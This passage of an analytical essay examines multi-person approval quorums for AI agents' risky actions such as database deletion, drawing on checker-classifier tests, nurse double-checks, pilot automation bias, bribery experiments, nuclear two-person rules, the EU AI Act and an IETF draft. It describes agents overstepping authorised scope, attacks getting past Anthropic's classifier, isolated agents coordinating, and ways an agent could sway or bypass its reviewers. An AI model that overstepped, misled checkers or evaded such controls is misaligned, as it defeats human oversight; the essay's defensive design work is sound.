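The commands in this study were mostly ordinary ones aimed at the wrong target, whereas those in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous in themselves. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't mention that colleagues' files had to be kept. A checker can't reliably enforce a limit it hasn't been given. Stronger models did not reliably help. When the limits were stated, the checkers missed far fewer violations and blocked less legitimate work. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits in their instructions, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

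Deleting a database is a problem of this second kind, since the same command is harmless or disastrous depending on which database it names. Before giving a checker a veto, the company would have to write down which databases the agent may delete and under what conditions, and make those limits binding. In one test of Codex, the checker rated 76 actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

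### A checker with the agent's weaknesses

The main objection to an automated checker is that it may share the agent's faults or be misled by the agent's arguments. In Qwen Code, the same model served as both agent and checker. The other two products used different models from the same company, which may still have learned similar mistakes. Running the checker separately may not be enough either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents found a way to communicate and coordinate.

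Anthropic's classifier has some protection against persuasion. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The agent cannot use explanations to get a command approved, and the classifier did better in tests when Anthropic withheld this material. By contrast, a separate Claude Code feature checks whether the agent has reached its goal based only on what the agent has shown in the conversation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a vague goal such as finishing the project "is satisfiable by an assertion".

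Withholding information from checkers can also make them miss violations. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, when a command identified a job only by number, the checkers missed 60% of violations without the results of earlier commands and 4% with them. A checker for database deletions would similarly need information about which database is live. This should come from a record that the agent cannot edit, because false data could otherwise mislead the checker, as happened with LayerZero's verifier.

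Even so, the classifier makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The safety company Apollo Research later got 12% of its attacks past the classifier, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with Anthropic's experiment if users review such changes carefully and are rarely asked to do so, rather than facing dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

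Giving the checker only a veto limits the harm a bad checker can do, because it cannot approve requests. If the agent deceives it completely, the company still has its human quorum, which is no weaker than before unless the engineers have come to rely on the checker. Such reliance is a real risk, which is a reason to plant some test requests that the checker has been set to let through.

A faulty checker can also block legitimate actions. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from its own staff, but in Yang and colleagues' operations tasks, the three checkers blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions before anyone stated the limits. The company therefore needs a way to overrule mistaken vetoes. For certain categories, such as sending secrets outside the company, Claude Code makes users leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A company that did the same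 for database deletions would have to require a quorum for the manual route too. Otherwise, the agent would need to persuade only one engineer to run the command.

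## Double checks in hospitals, cockpits and laboratories: what a second person adds

The permission-prompt experiments tested each reviewer alone, so the effect of adding a second reviewer can only be calculated from their results. Hospitals, airlines and government offices have required a second person for decades, and researchers have measured the effect directly. In most of these studies, the second person added less than a fully independent judgement would have, and in one corruption experiment two people behaved worse than one.

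### Nurses who check each other

Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports on a study of 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded how each check went. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

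The study distinguishes two kinds of check. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the prescription before comparing the result with the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares something that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying it contains the five milligrams the patient is due.

The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of them, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. Double-checking under these rules had no significant association with errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, with a range of uncertainty from 35% lower to 21% higher. A moderate benefit is still possible, especially since only 231 doses had a missing or incomplete check to compare against. The 36 independent checks are far too few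 to measure the effect of independent checking.

Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which the rules did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for doses where the check was optional and not done. Nurses who ask for an optional check may simply be more careful. They may also want to find out whether the dose is right, while nurses following the rule may only want the required signature. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

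Other research has not settled whether double-checking reduces errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 review that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observations and interviews with staff on children's wards, helps explain why primed checks are so common. The wards required two signatures, and nurses who were short of time and colleagues could get them with a primed check. Some also thought a full check was pointless for a familiar drug and patient. "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today," one said. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff identified or avoided a median of six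 of eight planted errors and hazards, but performed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps.

An AI agent that asks engineers to approve deleting a database primes them by saying that the database is an old copy. For an independent check, the company could show an engineer both that database and the supposed original, and ask which one customers' programs are using before revealing which one the agent wants to delete.

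### Pilots and wrong advice from a computer

Pilots face something closer to an AI agent's recommendation, since cockpit computers report events and recommend responses. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for the US space agency NASA, describes a simulated flying task that 48 students performed alone and 96 performed in pairs, with a computer aid that did the same. The aid failed to announce an event on six occasions and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges and map were always right.

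Students working alone missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better. If two students had checked the gauges independently and either could have corrected the other, a pair would be expected to miss only about 0.6 events and follow about 1.8 wrong instructions.

The second student was a weak safeguard in one respect, because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilot could press the buttons. But real approvers are often in a similar position. An engineer who receives an approval request usually has other work and may assume that the colleague who answered first checked it properly.

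Both members of a pair also read the same advice, which strongly affects their attention. In a separate experiment with 80 students, the aid improved overall performance from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89, but students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. A second person with the same aid does not remove that weakness, much as a second server reading the same false data did not help LayerZero's verifier.

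Skitka also tried three remedies on the solo students and the pairs. Reminding them on screen to verify each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling them in training that they must verify. Explaining how people come to over-rely on such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

In an aviation psychology journal, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion about pairs. The evidence that a second crew member adds nothing still comes from students with a few minutes' practice. A parallel NASA study found that professional two-person crews make these errors, but it tested no pilots flying alone, so it doesn't show whether a lone pilot would make more.

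### When each person counts on the other

People often put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. The group shares responsibility, and nobody can tell who did the work. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured this in people who monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Those with a partner cross-checked the system less and found 25% fewer of its failures. Even with both partners' results combined, the teams did no better than people working alone.

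A 25% drop in effort would not normally cancel the benefit of a second person. If one person alone catches a share d of failures, and two loafing partners each independently catch 0.75d, the pair catches

1 − (1 − 0.75d)² = 1.5d − 0.5625d²

which is more than d unless d exceeds about 89%. The missing team advantage therefore suggests either that people working alone caught nearly everything, or that partners tended to miss the same failures.

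When participants in that study expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored as well as people working alone, and the teams did better than individuals. The company could do the same by recording what each engineer checked and reviewing it with them individually. A general announcement that people are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots different levels of accountability in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but that could be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully.

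The same pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. An engineer who approved deleting a database may sincerely but wrongly remember checking its activity log first, so the company would do better to record the check when it happens.

Effort also depends on whether the second person sees the first one's answer. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, a task modelled on breast cancer screening. In each of two experiments, about 20 people inspected the images alone and about 40 did so in pairs, one partner after the other.

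In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. There was no sign of loafing. Teams found more targets than individuals did but also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the marks and spent significantly less time searching than the first. They found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, though the marks may have led them to some of the targets. Teams still found more targets than individuals did.

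Cymek describes a similar result from a simulated chemical plant, where second checkers checked substantially less if they saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, but not if they had to judge without them. In another experiment, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had read it first. A less reliable first reader did not have this effect. At the company, it is therefore most important to hide the first approval from the second engineer when it comes from a colleague everyone trusts.

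### Deference to rank

Rank probably makes this worse, although the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Zhao and colleagues report that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's preparation, and Cymek cites interviews in which health workers described deferring to authority during double checks. Neither reports how many errors get through as a result.

In the best-known example from aviation, a KLM captain began to take off in fog at Tenerife in 1977 while another airliner was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain answered emphatically that it was, and nobody challenged the answer. The collision killed 583 people. Unlike most reviewers in the permission-prompt experiments, the engineer had noticed the danger, but could stop the take-off only by persuading a superior.

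Courts martial have traditionally taken votes from the most junior officer upwards, so that nobody has to contradict a superior who has already spoken. An approval system can achieve more by hiding all votes until everyone has voted.

### Two officials and one bribe

The studies of nurses, pilots and inspectors involve people who want to get the answer right. Organisations also use second approvers to guard against people who don't want to get it right, a practice anti-corruption guidelines call the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

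The participant playing the briber could offer the official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official received. An official who accepted then chose whether to return the favour. Returning it cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who returned favours could expect more bribes.

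In some groups, two officials had to decide together, first voting separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal. In one version each official received the full tripled bribe, and in another they split it.

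| | One official | Two officials, full bribe each | Two officials, bribe split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt deals completed | 25% | 47% | 42% |
| Completed after the officials agreed at once | – | 24% | 22% |
| Officials disagreed at first | – | 32% | 39% |
| Of those disagreements, share that ended in a corrupt deal | – | 73% | 53% |

*Shares of all possible deals, except in the last row.*

Adding a second official with a veto nearly doubled corruption, apparently because officials who had first voted for the honest choice gave in. If the separate first votes had been final, only 24% or 22% of the deals would have gone through (second row), about the same as with one official. This comparison isn't exact, because officials might have voted differently if they had known the first vote was final, and in later rounds they had already influenced each other.

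Only about 12% of the statements in the partners' messages mentioned harm to others. More than three quarters of the time, the other partner replied by arguing for keeping the profitable relationship going, and 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal. Compared with individuals, pairs returned the favour more often for large bribes and somewhat less often for small ones, apparently to teach the briber to pay more.

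Later experiments had mixed results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put two people on the briber's side instead. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. In a student's seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) found that letting two bribe-takers communicate made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against Schikora's explanation.

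A second person seems to work better as a monitor than as a partner. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, in which bribery fell substantially when a monitor might detect, report and punish it. Schikora's second official, by contrast, shared in the proceeds of every deal and so had a reason not to object.

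Engineers who approve a database deletion may share an interest in saying yes, though a milder one than a bribe from the agent would create. If all five are behind schedule on the same migration, each gains from a quick approval. Someone from another team, whose work doesn't depend on the migration, would be closer to the monitor's position.

### What a single dissenter changes

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after hearing several actors all name the same wrong line. The participants had no stake in the answer, but they went along with the actors about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake.

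When one actor gave the right answer, participants followed the majority about a quarter as often as when the actors were unanimous. They also followed it less often when the dissenter named a different wrong line. A single opponent had little effect, but participants erred about 14% of the time against two opponents and about 32% against three.

In a 2-of-5 quorum, the second engineer sees at most one earlier approval, so this kind of pressure should be slight. In a 5-of-9 quorum with a running count on the screen, the fifth approver sees that four colleagues have already said yes. Asch's participants gave in even though they could see the right answer for themselves. Engineers may have better reasons to defer, since a colleague's approval is some evidence that the request is sound, provided the colleague checked it.

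### Separate votes or open discussion

Cymek's first experiment and Schikora's first votes both support keeping judgements separate. A breast cancer screening study cited by Cymek offers some further support from practice. Radiologists found marginally more cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's result, though they also raised slightly more false alarms.

After a series of accidents in which the crew was at fault, airlines introduced crew resource management. Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain that this training teaches pilots to use their teammates' opinions and abilities. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes a finding that captains of crews with fewer errors voiced more plans and asked for more information. This is only a correlation, which might arise because easy flights lead to fewer errors and leave more time to talk. Still, a captain can't act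 on a warning light that only the co-pilot has seen unless the co-pilot mentions it.

Discussion may also pool less knowledge than expected. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups mostly discussed what every member already knew, and often failed to bring out facts that only one member had. When a quorum reviews an AI agent's proposed action, the information all members share is likely to be the agent's own account.

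Whether separate votes or discussion is safer depends partly on what a refusal does. Suppose that each engineer has a 30% chance of noticing that a request is dangerous. If two must approve and either can block, separate votes stop 51% of dangerous requests. If they then talk, and a lone objector gives in 73% of the time, as in Schikora's worst case, the rate falls to 20%. Under this rule, discussion after the vote can only turn a block into an approval.

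Under an ordinary 2-of-5 rule, one refusal cannot block a request, and if all five engineers vote separately, they stop only 3% of dangerous requests. If an engineer who notices the danger can warn the others before the action goes ahead, and always convinces them, the group stops 83%. Real objectors would be less persuasive, so the figure would be lower, but a warning is almost the only way a minority can stop a mistake under this rule.

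Discussion also has a legitimate use under a veto rule, because it can correct mistaken refusals of sound requests. An engineer may refuse because they misread the database's name, and a colleague could clear that up in a minute. If the refusal stood anyway, the request would have to start again with fresh votes, though the delay would do little harm if the deletion can wait.

Published procedures combine separate judgement with discussion by putting the separate judgements first. In a true independent check, nurses work separately and then compare their results. Zhao and colleagues recommend supporting both independent verification and safe communication during the check. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for forecasting, also makes the answers anonymous. Experts answer, receive a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise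 their own answers over several rounds. A junior expert can contradict a senior one without either knowing it, and everyone still learns of a doubt that only one expert raised.

Schikora's officials also voted separately before they talked, so voting first is not enough protection on its own. With only two of them, each knew who had disagreed, and they had a profit to protect. Five engineers who know each other's areas and writing styles would find it hard to stay anonymous. The company would also need someone to write the summary between rounds. The agent could do it in seconds, but it would then be choosing how the others hear about an objection to its own request.

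## Two-person requirements in European AI law and nuclear weapons practice

European Union law on AI requires a second person's check for only one kind of system, while the US military forbids almost anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. The European rule requires two people to check whether a computer has identified the right person, and the American rule requires two people to watch each other for mistakes and unauthorised acts. Neither rule requires them to decide whether the action that follows is wise.

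### Two people for a face match

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on human oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

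Article 14(5) adds a second person for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. For example, a stadium that uses such a system to spot banned fans may not act on a match unless at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

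Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt, but only where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself. In these uses, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm.

Article 14(4) requires providers to supply every high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily. It does not require anyone to measure whether the overseers catch errors. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since on-screen reminders to verify had no effect on the students in Skitka's flying task.

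### A rule that starts in December 2027

The two-person requirement does not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were behind schedule. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date.

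The Act covers systems installed before that date only if their design changes significantly afterward, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A privately run stadium that installs face recognition in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without a second verifier.

The same amendments weakened a general duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 14(5) still requires the verifiers to be competent.

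### What "separately" leaves open

The word "separately" seems to require two acts of verification. A supervisor who countersigns a colleague's result without looking at the images has verified nothing. But Article 14 does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, or whether both may rely on the same blurred image. Two people can each carry out a check without forming independent judgements, as with the nurses' double checks.

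The Act's introductory Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It also suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough, although a log does not show how carefully each person checked.

Article 14(5) also doesn't specify what happens when a verifier refuses, and it doesn't clearly prevent the stadium from asking other employees until two agree. The psychologist David White and colleagues reported in 2014 that Australian passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of people who presented someone else's photo. If two verifiers each make that mistake independently, both confirm a false match 2% of the time. If the stadium can try up to five employees to get two confirmations, the rate rises to 15%, slightly worse than with a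 single verifier.

White's results also raise doubts about what "training" guarantees. Officers with more experience or training were no more accurate, although some individuals were very good. A stadium that wanted competent verifiers would do better to test them on pairs of faces than to count the courses they have taken. Practitioners quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise stress that an overseer has to know when to question a result.

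Regulators may find these requirements hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that established methods can check a system's documentation or cybersecurity against set standards, but cannot easily check whether human oversight is effective. It is much easier for an inspector to count the names in a log than to find out whether one verifier simply followed the other.

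Official guidance could settle some of these questions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) concern which systems count as high-risk and defer guidance on how to meet the requirements. Even then, the guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Nobody alone with the weapon

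US nuclear rules are more precise about competence. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), a safety manual last changed in 2021, requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures "in the task being performed", so rank or general training alone does not qualify someone as the second person.

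The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) also requires team members to be trained in nuclear safety, designated for the particular task, and certified under a programme that assesses their reliability. Anyone who sees an incorrect or unauthorised act must act immediately to stop it and then report it. The second person therefore has a veto and a duty to use it, whereas the flight engineer at Tenerife could only try to persuade the captain.

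The Air Force marks no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone. Staff must report a violation whenever a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even without signs of tampering. Other rules prevent pairings that would satisfy the headcount without providing a real check. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard controlling the entrance can't be the partner of somebody inside. Where two combination locks protect a control centre during maintenance, nobody may know both combinations.

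The U.S. Air Force now claims less for the two-person rule than it once did. In 2013 it described the rule's purpose as making sure that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act". The current instruction refers to minimising and detecting opportunities for such an act, which is more realistic, since one partner may look away at the wrong moment.

This kind of check works because nuclear maintenance is slow and visible enough for a colleague to interrupt a wrong step. An AI agent can delete a database in seconds, usually too fast for a watching engineer to stop it. Disconnecting the database for two weeks before deleting it would give engineers a similar chance to step in.

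### Launch crews confirm the order

The two-person rule covers the people who handle nuclear weapons, but not the decision to use them. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains that only the president can authorise their use. The president may ask military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the president's order.

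To order a nuclear launch, a president gives military officials a set of personal codes, reportedly printed on a card. Once they have confirmed the president's identity, US Strategic Command passes the order to the forces that will carry it out. At a missile silo, two people have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. US Air Force doctrine lists the two-person rule separately from another safeguard, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without an authorised code. Such a lock is an executor in the sense used for approval quorums.

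These steps establish that the order is genuine and prevent one rogue officer from launching a missile, but they do not let the crew decide whether to start a nuclear war. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), Strategic Command measures the probability that crews will receive a valid order and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". By that measure, a crew that paused to debate a valid order would count as less reliable.

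Personnel higher in the chain of command have some room for judgement, because military personnel must follow an order only if it is lawful and comes from a competent authority. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than to a refusal.

Authentication also depends on keeping the credential secure, because a valid code shows only that the sender has the code, just as a valid signature at Ronin showed only that somebody had the key. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts reports that Bill Clinton lost his codes for months and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 assassination attempt.

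### Why one person decides

Speed is the main argument for leaving the launch decision to one person. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

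That argument is much weaker when no missiles are on the way. Some members of Congress and outside analysts want the president to consult Congress before using nuclear weapons in less extreme circumstances, though they accept that there would be no time to do so during an attack. In a poll cited by Knight-Boyle, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

A briefing also has more influence when only one person decides. Harry Truman learned of the atomic bomb project only after becoming president, less than four months before Hiroshima. Knight-Boyle notes that the first detailed memo Truman read treated the bomb's use as settled and stated that the target "was always expected to be Japan". Some historians therefore argue that Truman inherited the decision more than he made it, although he could still have stopped the bombings. An agent that writes its own requests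 has similar influence over whoever decides on them, and adding people who merely confirm the decision does not reduce that influence.

### Six warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. It was supposed to carry 12 cruise missiles without warheads, six on each of two racks called pylons. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), an official inquiry, traced the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot had replaced one of the two pylons with another, but their daily work documents continued to list the original, whose missiles still had their warheads.

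Four groups should have found the nuclear warheads before the flight. The crew that opened the storage facility did not properly check the missiles, and the crew that towed them, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew each then failed to verify the payload properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer inspected one pylon before the flight, but it was the one without nuclear warheads. The missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours until a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads. A separate U.S. Air Force investigation concluded that the bomb wing at Minot had violated the bomber safety rules.

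The four checks were far from independent because the groups shared the same wrong belief about what they were moving and the same relaxed habits. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had started connecting the tow vehicle before the check was finished. The markings identifying harmless missiles had shrunk from placards and orange cones to a sheet of paper. Crews had stopped recording serial numbers and signing for the missiles at each handover, although the Air Force had kept that practice for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some crews did not think "verify" meant a physical check.

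The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back the signed handovers and storing nuclear weapons apart from harmless missiles. It warned that better procedures would not be enough, because attention to the nuclear mission had declined since the Cold War. Inspections had also failed to detect the shortcuts.

Minot shows that a safeguard can fail before any vote takes place. Strict rules for nuclear weapons give little protection if everyone believes the aircraft carries none. Similarly, the 2-of-5 quorum protects a live database only if the executor recognises it as live. If the agent maintains the labels that distinguish live databases from test copies, it could delete a live database mislabelled as a test copy without the engineers receiving a request. The company could follow the Board's advice on storage by keeping live databases under a separate account, so that permission to delete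 test copies does not apply to them.

### Which question the approvers answer

Members of an authentication quorum check that the right person gave the order, while members of a judgement quorum decide whether the action is right. The nuclear launch procedure is an authentication quorum, so adding people to it does not make a bad but genuine order less likely to go ahead. The European rule requires judgement, but only about a single fact, so two verifiers may agree that the camera has recognised a banned fan without considering whether the ban was fair.

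| Use of AI | What is in doubt | What the approvers need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| An agent receives an emailed instruction to pay a supplier | Whether the finance director sent it | Who gave the order |
| A camera system matches a face to a list | Whether it is the same person | Whether the match is correct |
| An agent proposes deleting a database | Whether the deletion is justified | Whether the action is right |
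| Staff order an agent to stop during an incident | Whether the order comes from authorised staff | Who gave the order |

For the database, authentication adds almost nothing, because everyone already knows that the agent made the request. The risk is that engineers who should judge whether the database should be deleted will only check that the ticket is genuine and the command matches it. The form can make this less likely by asking each engineer why the database is no longer needed.

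A payment may need both kinds of approval. A call to the finance director on a known number can establish that the instruction is real, but a deceived director may still confirm a payment to a fraudster. For a large sum, someone else would also have to check that the company owes the money.

Stopping an agent is closer to the nuclear case, since delay can be harmful and a mistaken stop is usually reversible. The staff member who receives the order has good reason to confirm who gave it but little reason to debate it. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so people have time to judge whether the problem has been fixed.

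The two kinds of quorum also need different approvers. Someone can learn to authenticate an order in an afternoon, but judging a deletion requires knowing the systems that depend on the database. If only two of the five engineers know this and the other three approve whatever looks routine, a harmful request can pass even if both experts would have refused it. Under the Air Force's standard, the other three would not qualify for this task until they could detect a wrong deletion.

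## A draft standard for quorums over AI agents

EP-QUORUM, by Iman Schrock of the company EMILIA Protocol, specifies in detail how software should count approvals for an AI agent's actions, which the European and American two-person rules do not. Schrock posted version 04 on 6 September 2026 as an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 10 March 2027 unless Schrock renews it. The company has a product called EMILIA Quorum, so it has an interest in the approach. The draft is still useful because it is precise enough to check and lists what it fails to prevent.

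### One payment, three officials

The draft's example policy requires three approvals in a fixed order, from program officer Rivera, authorising official Chen and inspector general Okafor. Suppose they work for a government agency and must approve a $2.4 million payment that its AI agent would make to a supplier. A companion draft, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), describes how each of them would approve it.

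The agent's request becomes a record with fixed fields, such as the recipient, the amount and the policy that applies. Software converts the record to a standard format and calculates its hash. Each official then gets a separate form to sign. The form contains that hash, a hash of the exact policy version, the official's name, an expiry time and a random number shared by all three forms. This number prevents anyone from combining Rivera's approval of one attempt with Chen's approval of another.

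The official's device must generate the readable description from the record itself, not from separately supplied text. Rivera reads the description, gives a fingerprint or PIN, and signs with a key on the device. A program called the orchestrator collects the signatures and rejects unsuitable ones as they arrive. The executor repeats every check before paying instead of relying on the orchestrator's checks. It must also get the policy from its own source, because an attacker could otherwise submit one valid signature with a policy that requires only one.

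Schrock publishes 11 basic test cases, which would work out as follows for the three officials.

| Approvals presented | Result |
|---|---|
| Rivera, Chen and Okafor, in that order, within 15 minutes | Passes |
| Any two of the three, under a policy that requires two in any order | Passes |
| Only Rivera and Chen | Fails: too few |
| Chen, then Rivera, then Okafor | Fails: wrong order |
| Rivera in two of the three roles | Fails: same person twice |
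| Rivera and Chen using the same device key | Fails: same key twice |
| Rivera, Chen and an official who is not on the list for this action | Fails: not eligible |
| All three, but Okafor's approval is for a different amount | Fails: different action |
| All three, but Okafor signs 20 minutes after Rivera | Fails: too late |
| All three, but one signature is invalid | Fails: invalid signature |
| All three, but Okafor's form refers to the wrong earlier approval | Fails, if the policy requires proof of order |

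Unlike an ordinary k-of-n quorum, the ordered mode fixes who must approve. If a policy requires two ordered approvals from a list of five, the first two people on the list must give them, and the other three cannot stand in. If each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a request, the ordered mode lowers the chance of a wrongful approval from 8.1% to 1%. But if each person is also unavailable 10% of the time, the chance that a request is blocked for lack of approvers rises from 0.05% to 19%.

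The limit of 15 minutes (900 seconds) between the first approval and the last is only a default. A short window limits how long an attacker can exploit a half-finished quorum, which was the weakness at Drift. But if Chen and Okafor each start their review only after the previous official has signed, they share those 15 minutes, which is very little time to investigate a $2.4 million payment. They would have to do most of the checking before Rivera signs, or the agency would need a longer window. The times also come from the forms, where a dishonest orchestrator could backdate them, so the executor has to enforce expiry separately, using a trusted clock.

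### Rejecting on any doubt

Schrock requires the executor to fail closed, which means it must not act if anything is missing, malformed or unrecognised. The companion draft extends this to information the executor cannot obtain. If the policy requires an up-to-date check that Chen's key is still valid, and the service that holds this information is down, the payment has to wait. When LayerZero's verifier lost its outside data provider, it instead carried on with the two altered nodes.

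The drawback is that anyone who can disrupt the process can block payments. One invalid signature makes the whole quorum fail, even if enough of the others presented are valid. An organisation whose safeguards block urgent work will want a way around them, which Google calls a breakglass mechanism in its guidance on building secure systems. Google recommends generally limiting access to the team responsible for keeping services running, monitoring every use closely and testing the mechanism regularly. An agent that maintains a company's systems does much of that team's work, so the company would have to make sure the agent cannot use the mechanism.

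Failing closed also achieves nothing if the agent can avoid the check. Schrock's companion draft grades deployments by where the check takes place. In the strongest deployments, the system that carries out the action, such as the payment system, does the check itself. In a weaker version, a program sits between the agent and the credentials it needs. This protects well against an agent's mistakes, but whoever controls the program's code can bypass it, and that may include an agent that maintains the company's software.

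### What a refusal does

In an ordinary multisig, a signer refuses a request by not signing, which looks the same as being absent. Under Schrock's rules, an official can also sign a refusal. The signature shows who refused which action, and the refusal is final for that attempt. The agent could still submit the same payment as a new attempt, so the agency would need its own rule against repeated requests.

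The effect of one refusal is less clear when a policy requires only two approvals out of three. Schrock describes a refusal as final, but also as evidence that the organisation "can weigh". The executor's ten checks cover only approvals, so if the orchestrator failed to pass on Okafor's refusal, the checks would not reveal it, and Rivera's and Chen's approvals would be enough.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a more explicit rule, with separate thresholds for approvals and refusals. A request fails if refusals reach the refusal threshold or if any reviewer with a veto refuses. It passes if approvals reach the approval threshold, and anything else goes to a higher level. The reviewers can be automated, but the rule would work equally well for five engineers.

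The table applies it to the 2-of-5 quorum, using the refusal rates from the permission-prompt experiments. It assumes that all five engineers vote independently before anything happens and that each refuses 3% of harmless requests.

| Effect of refusals | Dangerous requests blocked, reviewers like Anthropic's testers | Dangerous requests blocked, reviewers like Yan's participants | Harmless requests blocked |
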